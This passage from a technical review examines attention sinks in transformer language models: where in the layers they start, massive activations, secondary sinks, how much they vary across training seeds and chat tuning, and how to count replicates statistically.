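| 30 long texts | 64 | 2 | 28 |
| The same 30 | 256 | 0 | 30 |
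| The same 30 | 1,024 | 0 | 30 |
| 500 long texts, including the 30 | 256 | 1 | 499 |

The 30 texts give the best-controlled comparison because only the length changes, but the onset moved in just two of them. In the larger collections the texts also differ between lengths, but the drop from 44 early onsets to one is too large to be chance. Qwen3's onset therefore depends somewhat on the prompt at 64 tokens and hardly at all at 256.

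Dilution may explain this, if the layer 3 heads barely pass the cutoff on a short prompt and the layer 7 heads attend more strongly to position 0. Checking the scores of individual layer 3 heads would test this explanation.

The effect of length varies by model. In Qwen2.5, 429 of 500 long texts cut to 256 tokens had their onset at layer 4, and the other 71 never reached the quorum in the layers measured. Reporting only the median onset would leave out one prompt in seven. Those 71 prompts may still have a sink. At 64 tokens, every prompt reached the quorum at the loosest settings, but as few as 72% did at the strictest, so many of the 71 may have a sink in slightly less than half of the heads. The sink may also be on another token, since the test covers only position 0.

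### Is the layer a fixed property of the model?

Two other papers report that the onset layer does not depend on the prompt. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that attention to the first token in Llama-2-7B jumps at around layer 2, and describes this onset as a fixed property of the model's depth and architecture. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that each model has its own fixed onset layer, which is layer 5 in Pythia 410M.

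Li and colleagues base their claim on a curve of attention against depth, averaged over the whole dataset, which can hide a minority of prompts with a different onset layer. In Qwen3, the 10 early prompts could raise the average at layer 3 by at most a fifth of the maximum, and a reader would probably still place the onset at the large jump at layer 7. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues have stronger evidence because they show the spread as well as the mean, on 7,500 school mathematics problems and 5,000 examples each of code, web prose and harder mathematics. But they did not test Qwen3 or the GLM models. GLM-Z1 still has widely spread onsets at 256 tokens, so a fixed layer is not a general rule.

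The two sides agree more about massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the massive activation as deterministic, and Yang and Song found much the same in Qwen3. Yang and Song called an activation extreme if the largest value in a layer's output was at least 10,000 times the median. An extreme activation first appeared at layer 6 in all 50 prompts, whether the sink formed at layer 3 or at layer 7. Any threshold from 2,000 to 20,000 times the median gave the same result.

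*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also places the start of Qwen3-8B's main sink at layer 6, using hidden states. Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced the extreme values to block 14 of 72, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. That is the feed-forward block of the seventh layer, or layer 6 when counting from zero. Attention heads first receive its output in layer 7, so an onset of 6 in one paper and 7 in another can describe the same event. Qwen2.5-7B has the same one-layer gap, with the sink starting at layer 3 in Wong and colleagues' table and at layer 4 by Yang and Song's attention criterion.

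The 10 early prompts don't fit this sequence, because their sinks form three layers before the extreme activation. Something else must make the heads in layer 3 attend to position 0. However, this finding depends on a strict cutoff for the activation. A cutoff ratio below 2,000 also counts moderate outliers in earlier layers. The usual 100/1,000 rule requires a ratio of only 1,000, so under that rule the activation may not come after the sink.

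The hidden states may also start to change before any head crosses a cutoff. Yang and Song compared prompts at the same layer of the same model and tried to predict which would soon form a sink. Adding measures of how the tokens' vectors spread over different directions raised average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predictions rank prompts that form a sink above those that don't) by 0.107 for sinks within two layers and 0.053 for sinks within three. It made no clear difference within four layers. On 372 new Qwen3 prompts, the gains within two and three layers were close to zero. The early signal therefore appears in some sets of prompts but is too unreliable to define an onset.

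### First crossing and lasting sinks

An onset layer marks the first time a prompt meets the criterion, and the sink may be gone one layer later. Yang and Song therefore repeated their analysis with stricter versions, which require the quorum in two or three consecutive layers. Suppose a prompt has these shares of heads with a sink:

| Layer | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
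| Heads with a sink | 55% | 40% | 60% | 55% | 45% | 70% | 75% | 70% |

With a quorum of 50%, the onset is layer 6 if only one layer must pass, layer 8 if two consecutive layers must pass, and layer 11 if three must. Each result is correct under its own definition of onset. All three definitions would give layer 6 if the sink stayed above the quorum from that layer on.

Qwen2.5 usually keeps its sink after the first crossing, and Qwen3 does so on most prompts. GLM-4 typically has one long episode with brief interruptions. At the standard settings, GLM-Z1 had several separate episodes on every prompt Yang and Song examined.

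This probably explains why GLM-Z1's median moves so far in the grid. When a sink comes and goes, a slightly stricter cutoff can eliminate the whole first episode and move the onset to the next one. In the example above, raising the quorum from 50% to 60% moves the first crossing from layer 6 to layer 8, although no head's attention has changed.

GLM-Z1 still has no single onset layer when the criterion must be met in two consecutive layers. On the 500 texts of 256 tokens, the two-layer onset was layer 6 for 100 prompts, layer 7 for 260, layer 11 for 66, layer 12 for three and layer 16 for 71. The median is layer 7, but only 52% of the prompts have their onset there, and 28% have it at least four layers later. A two-layer onset also doesn't guarantee that the sink lasts beyond those two layers. For a model like this, listing every layer that meets the criterion on each prompt would be more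 informative.

The layer at which a sink ends also depends on how it is measured. *KVSink* (2025) found that the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B disappear by the end of the network. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report a similar pattern in several models. In roughly the last 15% of layers, the other tokens' vectors grow until the start token's vector is less than 10 times as long as theirs, down from more than 1,000 times. They also observe attention heads switching from the sink to the current or previous token.

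But the attention sink can outlast the large activation. LLaMA3-8B, one of their models, has a sink rate of 99.02% on Gu and colleagues' 64-token prompts. If the sinks had disappeared from the last 15% of layers, the rate could not have exceeded about 85%. So on short prompts, nearly all of this model's heads, even in the last layers, have a sink by the 0.3 criterion. The switch to nearby tokens may occur only in some models or only on longer text.

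### Layers that differ in kind

Identifying an onset layer assumes that every layer is equally able to attend to position 0. This isn't true of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which alternate full-attention layers with layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. In the windowed layers, position 0 gets zero weight once it falls outside the window. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues accordingly found that the start token's sink rate rises and falls from layer to layer. On a prompt much longer than the window, a rule that requires a sink in two consecutive layers would detect none, even if the sink were strong in every full-attention layer. Yang and Song instead average the sink strength over the next three full-attention layers.

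Qwen3.6-27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers (every fourth layer from 3 to 63). Even in those layers, its sinks rarely last. This table shows how many prompts had their first crossing at each layer, with ε = 0.3 and a quorum of one half.

| Prompt length and query window | Prompts tested | Layer 15 | Layer 47 | Layer 55 | Layer 59 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens, from position 16 | 50 | 41 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
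| 256 tokens, from position 16 | 50 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| 256 tokens, from position 64 | 45 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 28 |

At 64 tokens, Qwen3.6 appears to form its sink at layer 15. At 256 tokens, most prompts have no sink there, and starting the query window at position 64 removes all 11 prompts from the layer-15 group. Five prompts were too short for the later window, so the change of window itself must have removed at least six of the 11. For those prompts, the layer-15 result depended on attention from tokens between positions 16 and 63.

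With 256 tokens and the earlier window, 11 prompts met the criterion at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51. Six of the 11 at layer 47 met it for the first time there, so the other five must have had a sink at layer 15, lost it and regained it. Of the 27 prompts that met the criterion at any layer, only five still met it at the next full-attention layer.

Massive activations also grow and shrink from layer to layer in models of this kind. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that mix full attention with linear attention, which needs less computation because it summarises earlier text in a state of fixed size. They followed one sink token through the layers and found that its largest activation peaks just before each full-attention layer and then shrinks. To measure how much remains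 between peaks, they divided the activation in the intervening layers by the smaller of the two neighbouring peaks, capped the result at 1 and averaged it. In 1.3-billion-parameter models with one type of linear attention, the average was 18% with full attention in every twelfth layer, 27% in every sixth and 78% in every third.

An activation test on one layer of such a model could therefore pass or fail depending on how far away the next full-attention layer is. This doesn't fully explain Qwen3.6, because a peak before every full-attention layer suggests a sink in each of them. The peaks vary in size, and some may be too small to produce a sink, but nobody appears to have measured both peaks and sinks on the same Qwen3.6 prompts.

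### Secondary sinks

Tokens other than the first can become sinks partway through a model. Wong and colleagues call these secondary sinks, to distinguish them from primary sinks, which start at the same layer as the start token's sink and last as long. They found secondary sinks in long mathematical solutions written by DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model built on Qwen. In one solution, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 had ordinary vectors until the feed-forward block in layer 22 turned them towards the start token's direction and made them far longer. Many secondary sinks are on tokens with little meaning, such as spaces, line breaks and single digits.

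Wong and colleagues first located sinks by attention weight. For the larger survey they used a faster test, counting a token as a sink if its hidden state had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start token's. The table shows some of their results on 30 solutions to competition problems.

| Model | Primary sink starts | Most secondary sinks start | Secondary sinks found | Per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
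| Llama-3.1-8B | layer 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 3 | layers 11 and 12 | 32 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-14B | layer 4 | layer 22 | 75 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | layer 6 | layer 16 | 134 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | layer 6 | layers 8 and 9 | 7,662 | 255 |
| Qwen3-32B | layer 6 | layers 7, 8 and 9 | 33,727 | 1,124 |

The starting layers are fairly stable across texts. On another 500 solutions, 99.5% of DeepSeek-14B's secondary sinks again started at layer 22, and all of Qwen3-8B's at layer 16. The counts for the larger Qwen3 models are less convincing as counts of sinks. If 1,124 tokens were active in the same layer and shared all of a later token's attention equally, each would get less than 0.001 of it. The cosine test finds tokens that point in the sink direction, and most of these cannot also pass an attention cutoff of 0.3.

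Secondary sinks last for anything from two to 22 layers, which is about half of the network. Wong and colleagues found that they last longer if the feed-forward block that creates them produces a longer vector. If they measured duration with the cosine test, part of this relation is geometry. Suppose the block leaves a token with a vector of length $R$ in the sink direction, and later blocks add material of length $r$ at right angles to it. The cosine is then

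$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{R^2+r^2}}$$

which falls below 0.95 once $r$ exceeds about $0.33R$. A vector ten times longer can absorb ten times as much before it stops counting as a sink. The link between vector length and attention is more informative, because the test does not build it in. The longer the vector, the closer the secondary sink's attention score came to the start token's.

A sink rate for the first position misses secondary sinks completely, and measuring every position does not help much if the results are averaged over layers. Suppose a token in a 48-layer model passes the cutoff in every head while it is a sink and in no head otherwise. Its sink rate over the whole model is 46% if it is a sink for 22 layers and 4% if it is a sink for two. Averaging over prompts lowers the rate further, because secondary sinks occur at different positions in different texts. If only one of 30 prompts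 has a two-layer sink at position 1,120, the average rate for that position is 0.14%. The 64-token prompts common in this research are also too short to contain any of the three secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues show in DeepSeek-14B.

Averaging over layers also hides a change in the primary sink. In DeepSeek-14B, the start token's score falls towards the middle layers and is lowest around where the secondary sinks begin. Wong and colleagues suggest that the secondary sinks compensate for this decline. The secondary sinks could also be partly causing it, since the attention they receive must come from other tokens. Preventing them from forming and measuring the start token's score again would help separate the two explanations. Wong and colleagues could often prevent them by swapping in an average token's activations at an earlier layer, but they don't report how the start token's score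 changed.

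## Stability across training runs and model versions

LLaMA2-7B's sink rate of 92.47% describes one set of trained weights. A claim that models of this design have sinks also covers the models that would result from retraining with another random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the training text. A claim about an architecture is broader still, because people train the same architecture with different data, optimizer settings and training lengths. Most published sink rates come from a single training run, so on their own they support only a claim about that model.

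### Three runs of the same design

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained a small transformer three times, changing only the random seed. The model has about a million parameters, eight layers of four heads, and a vocabulary of 70 symbols. It trains on sequences of 96 symbols, learning to look up a value stored under a key and to predict each next symbol. The researchers measured sink mass, the average attention weight from later tokens to the first position across all heads and layers, with no cutoff. Sink mass was 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405 in the three runs.

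The uniform baseline for this measure at 96 tokens is 0.044. Rizwan and colleagues instead use 1/96, or 0.010, which is the even share for the last token only. They therefore describe their mean of 0.316 as about thirty times an even split, when it is closer to seven times. The run at 0.089 is only twice the baseline, so someone who had trained only that model could reasonably have reported that the design barely forms a sink.

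They also tested the models on 192, 384 and 768 tokens, far fewer than the million in the title. At 768 tokens, the first position's mean sink mass fell to 0.126, but the even-share baseline fell proportionally more, to 0.008, so the ratio of sink mass to baseline roughly doubled.

The spread between runs is too large to support the comparisons between architectures that the study set out to make. One alternative adds a gate to the attention output. A hybrid replaces six of the eight attention layers with linear attention, and a further version lets each layer choose among the outputs of earlier blocks (attention residuals). The last column of the table below is derived from the published spreads.

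| Design | Mean sink mass | Standard deviation over 3 runs | Drop from plain design | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 0.316 | 0.198 | – | – |
| With gate | 0.261 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.15 |
| Hybrid | 0.183 | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.13 |
| Hybrid with attention residuals | 0.202 | 0.180 | 0.114 | 0.15 |

No drop is much larger than its standard error, and the hybrids are hard to compare anyway because they never learned the lookup task. Rizwan and colleagues rightly call the gate result inconclusive. If the true effect were 0.055 and the spread stayed the same, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 180 runs of each design. Five runs of each would be enough for an effect as large as the one Rizwan and colleagues cite from a 15-billion-parameter model, where a gate cut first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. But their own gates stayed mostly open,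 with a mean value of 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the large model, so the experiment hardly tested what a working gate does.

They are more confident about the effect of the training objective. Three further runs, in which only the answer counted towards the loss, scored 0.051, 0.046 and 0.050, close to even attention. They overstate the difference when they describe the gap between the two objectives as far larger than the spread across seeds. The gap is 0.267, and the spread across the ordinary runs is 0.198. All three ordinary runs score above all three answer-only runs, but this would happen by chance one time in 20 if the objective made no difference. The spread fell from 0.198 to 0.003 when only the answer counted, which is more striking than the change in the mean.

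A change of seed could account for the whole of another reported difference. Sink mass was 0.095 in a single run with 15% of the filler symbols randomised and 0.438 in a single run with half of them randomised. Rizwan and colleagues say they used this comparison only to choose a setting, but they later cite it as evidence that sinks grow when less of the text is worth reading. In their three runs at the half-randomised setting, sink mass ranged from 0.089 to 0.455, which covers both values.

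### The same role in different places

A role can recur in every run while the parts that carry it change. McClendon and colleagues compared three runs of Pythia-410m and listed the three largest coordinates of the sink token's vector in each:

| Run | Largest coordinates at the sink token |
|---|---|
| Default seed | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

If the coordinates were chosen at random from 1,024, the runs would have no overlap about 97% of the time, so the choice looks random across runs. Within one run, it is very stable. The final top three coordinates were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and stayed the same on ten unrelated passages. A researcher who varied only the text could easily have mistaken these coordinates for a property of the architecture.

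The sink's position and the layer where the large activation starts also varied between seeds, so a sink rate measured only at the first position could miss the sink in some runs.

McClendon and colleagues infer that suppressing individual coordinates may fail because the sink will re-form on others, and say that the seed experiments confirm this. Those experiments show that the sink forms on different coordinates in separate runs, but they don't test whether it moves when it is suppressed in a trained model.

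Attention heads raise a similar problem because the heads in a layer have no fixed order. Head 7 in layer 3 may do something different in another run, so a comparison has to match heads by what they do. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 model designs with 7 to 124 million parameters. They trained each design with two to eight layers 50 times and each twelve-layer design five times. For every head in one run, they searched the same layer of each other run for the head with the most similar attention weights, measured by cosine similarity averaged over 100 prompts. A head's stability is the average of these highest similarities across the other runs.

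In models with eight layers of eight heads each, mean stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were usually the least stable, and the dip was deeper in deeper models. Training with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, raised stability in the deeper models and left perplexity nearly unchanged. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more for perplexity, although the correlations were small and noisy.

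A sink can inflate this score. Suppose two heads each give 0.9 of their attention to the first token and the other 0.1 to a single later token, which differs between the heads. The cosine between their weights is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, even though the heads agree only on the sink. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, partly because the first token's fixed weight on itself counts for more in a short prompt. Repeating the comparison without the first position would show how much of the agreement comes from other tokens.

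Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads. This is compatible with the Pythia results on coordinates because they measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment, which is unaffected by rotation. Two runs can therefore score as nearly identical even when their extreme values are in different coordinates.

### Emergence during training

In the standard 60-million-parameter model of Gu and colleagues, the sink emerges between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then keeps growing. How much it grows depends on the training settings. Gu and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and trained longer at some of the lower rates to compensate.

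| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.44% | 3.79 |
| 0.0008 | 20,000 | 32.23% | 3.70 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.81% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.29% | 3.67 |

The model in the bottom row predicts text slightly better than any of the others and has the lowest sink rate. The amount of sink therefore depends on more than how well a model has learned, and a sink rate reported for an architecture means little without the training recipe. Weight decay also has a large effect. The sink rate was 15.20% with no weight decay, 18.18% at the standard 0.1 and 41.08% at 0.5. It was 0.01% at 5.0, but that model had largely failed to learn.

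Gu and colleagues report one sink rate per setting and don't show how it varies across seeds. Changes in settings that seem to have almost no effect give a rough estimate of that variation. Four batch sizes gave rates between 16.19% and 18.18%, and three weight decays from 0 to 0.01 gave 15.20% to 15.39%. If those differences are mostly noise, runs of this model vary by a couple of percentage points, though this estimate will be too low if every run used the same seed. By that estimate, the effect of the learning rate is real, but the rise from 15.20% to 18.18% might be noise.

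This would make Gu's models much steadier than those of Rizwan and colleagues. Training length could explain the difference. Each of the million-parameter runs processed about 2.3 million symbols, fewer than Gu's models process in three steps. Some of those runs may have stopped before their sinks formed. The tasks are so different that this is only a guess, but training the same three models for longer would test it.

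Massive activations also develop gradually. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median throughout training in nine Pythia models. No model had massive activations at the start. The ratio was still rising in the middle layers when training ended, but in the earliest and latest layers it usually peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. A layer could therefore exceed a cutoff at step 50,000 and fall below it by step 143,000.

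A curve with five adjustable parameters, fitted separately to each of 188 layers, explained 98.4% of the variation over time on average. Growth within a run is therefore smooth, but the fit is not evidence that another run would follow the same curve. The error bars of 3% to 5% come from ten text samples, so they don't measure variation between runs either.

A rising ratio does not always mean a growing activation. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the ratio in layer 5 climbed steadily to about 400, even though the largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, because the median shrank faster. In Pythia-410m, the same three coordinates carried the role from step 4,000 onward, but their share of the sink token's squared length kept growing, from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training.

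### Base and chat versions

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on instructions and conversations. Gu and colleagues measured both versions of four models.

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 88.34% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 92.88% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 91.69% | 90.94% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 98.85% |

They conclude that instruction tuning has an insignificant effect. That fits the LLaMA models, where the change in LLaMA2-7B equals about four of its 1,024 heads. Mistral lost the equivalent of 94 heads, which is harder to dismiss. Those heads may have fallen just below the 0.3 cutoff on most prompts, or the first-position sink may have disappeared completely on about one prompt in ten. Both would give the same average rate, but only the second would worry an engineer who relies on the first token.

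A chat model starts from the base model's weights, so the two models don't count as separate training runs. Agreement between them shows that further training left the role in place, but not whether a new base model would develop the same role.

### What counts as a replicate

Prompts are the replicates for a claim about one trained model, but a claim about a training recipe needs replicate training runs. Testing a thousand more prompts on the run that scored 0.089 would estimate that run's score precisely, but it would not show that the next run scores 0.405.

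Averaging over $R$ runs with $P$ different prompts each gives a mean with variance

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{RP}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between runs and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ the spread between prompts within a run. Take the 0.198 from the plain design and suppose that $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.1. With three runs and 16 prompts each, the standard error is 0.115. A hundred times as many prompts lowers it to 0.114, while three more runs lower it to 0.08.

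Heads are poor replicates because those in one model train together and read the same residual stream, where a single massive activation can produce sinks in hundreds of them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two heads of the same model over repeated runs, $H$ heads carry as much information about their average as

$$\frac{H}{1+(H-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,024 heads are worth about ten.

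Results from different seeds may all come from one training run. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), "seed" refers to the random choice of heads used as a control group inside one trained model. For Pythia 1B, the single draw in the main results gave 36.05% and eight more draws averaged 8%, so the choice of heads mattered, but all nine draws describe the same weights. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies heads that help with ambiguous words by following nine separately trained copies of Pythia-14M through 154 checkpoints each.

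### Average, most or every prompt

Papers describe a role as present "on average", "in 95% of prompts" or "in every prompt". Four invented heads, each tested on 20 prompts with a cutoff of 0.3, show that a head can fit one of these descriptions but not another.

| Head | Sink scores | Mean | On average? | In 95% of prompts? | In every prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 on 17 prompts, 0.10 on 3 | 0.61 | yes | no | no |
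| B | 0.40 on 19, 0.10 on 1 | 0.385 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 0.31 on 19, 0.05 on 1 | 0.297 | no | yes | no |
| D | 0.32 on all 20 | 0.32 | yes | yes | yes |

Head A has by far the highest mean but fails on the most prompts. Head C passes on 95% of prompts but not on average, so passing on average is a separate criterion from passing on 95% of prompts, not a weaker version of it.

"In every prompt" can only mean every prompt that someone tested. If $n$ randomly chosen prompts all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, which is 14% for 20 prompts and 0.6% for 500. It takes 59 prompts without a failure to support the claim that at least 95% of similar prompts pass. The same formula applies to training runs, but there are usually far fewer of them. If three out of three runs pass, the training recipe could still fail up to 63% of the time.

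Resampling gives an interval for an average without assuming a bell curve. To resample by prompt, a researcher draws from the original prompts, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. The researcher then recomputes the score and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval for that trained model. To resample by run, the researcher draws whole runs in the same way, then draws prompts within each. If every run was tested on the same prompts, the researcher should use one draw of prompts for all the runs, since an unusual prompt may affect them all in the same way.

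Three runs with scores of 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405 can be resampled in only 27 equally likely ways. One of these draws contains only 0.089, and another only 0.455. Each has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at either end, so the interval runs from 0.089 to 0.455. Even this is too narrow, because resampling can't produce a score more extreme than those observed. The standard formula for small samples, which unlike resampling assumes a bell curve, gives a range from 0 to 0.81.

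Sampling of test inputs can contribute more uncertainty than variation between training runs. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares image networks with human brain scans, using five seeds for each learning rule. In one brain area, the standard deviation over seeds was at most 0.002, while uncertainty from sampling the test images gave an interval from −0.014 to 0.004 for the difference between an untrained network and a conventionally trained one. Adding images would therefore have reduced the uncertainty there far more than adding seeds.
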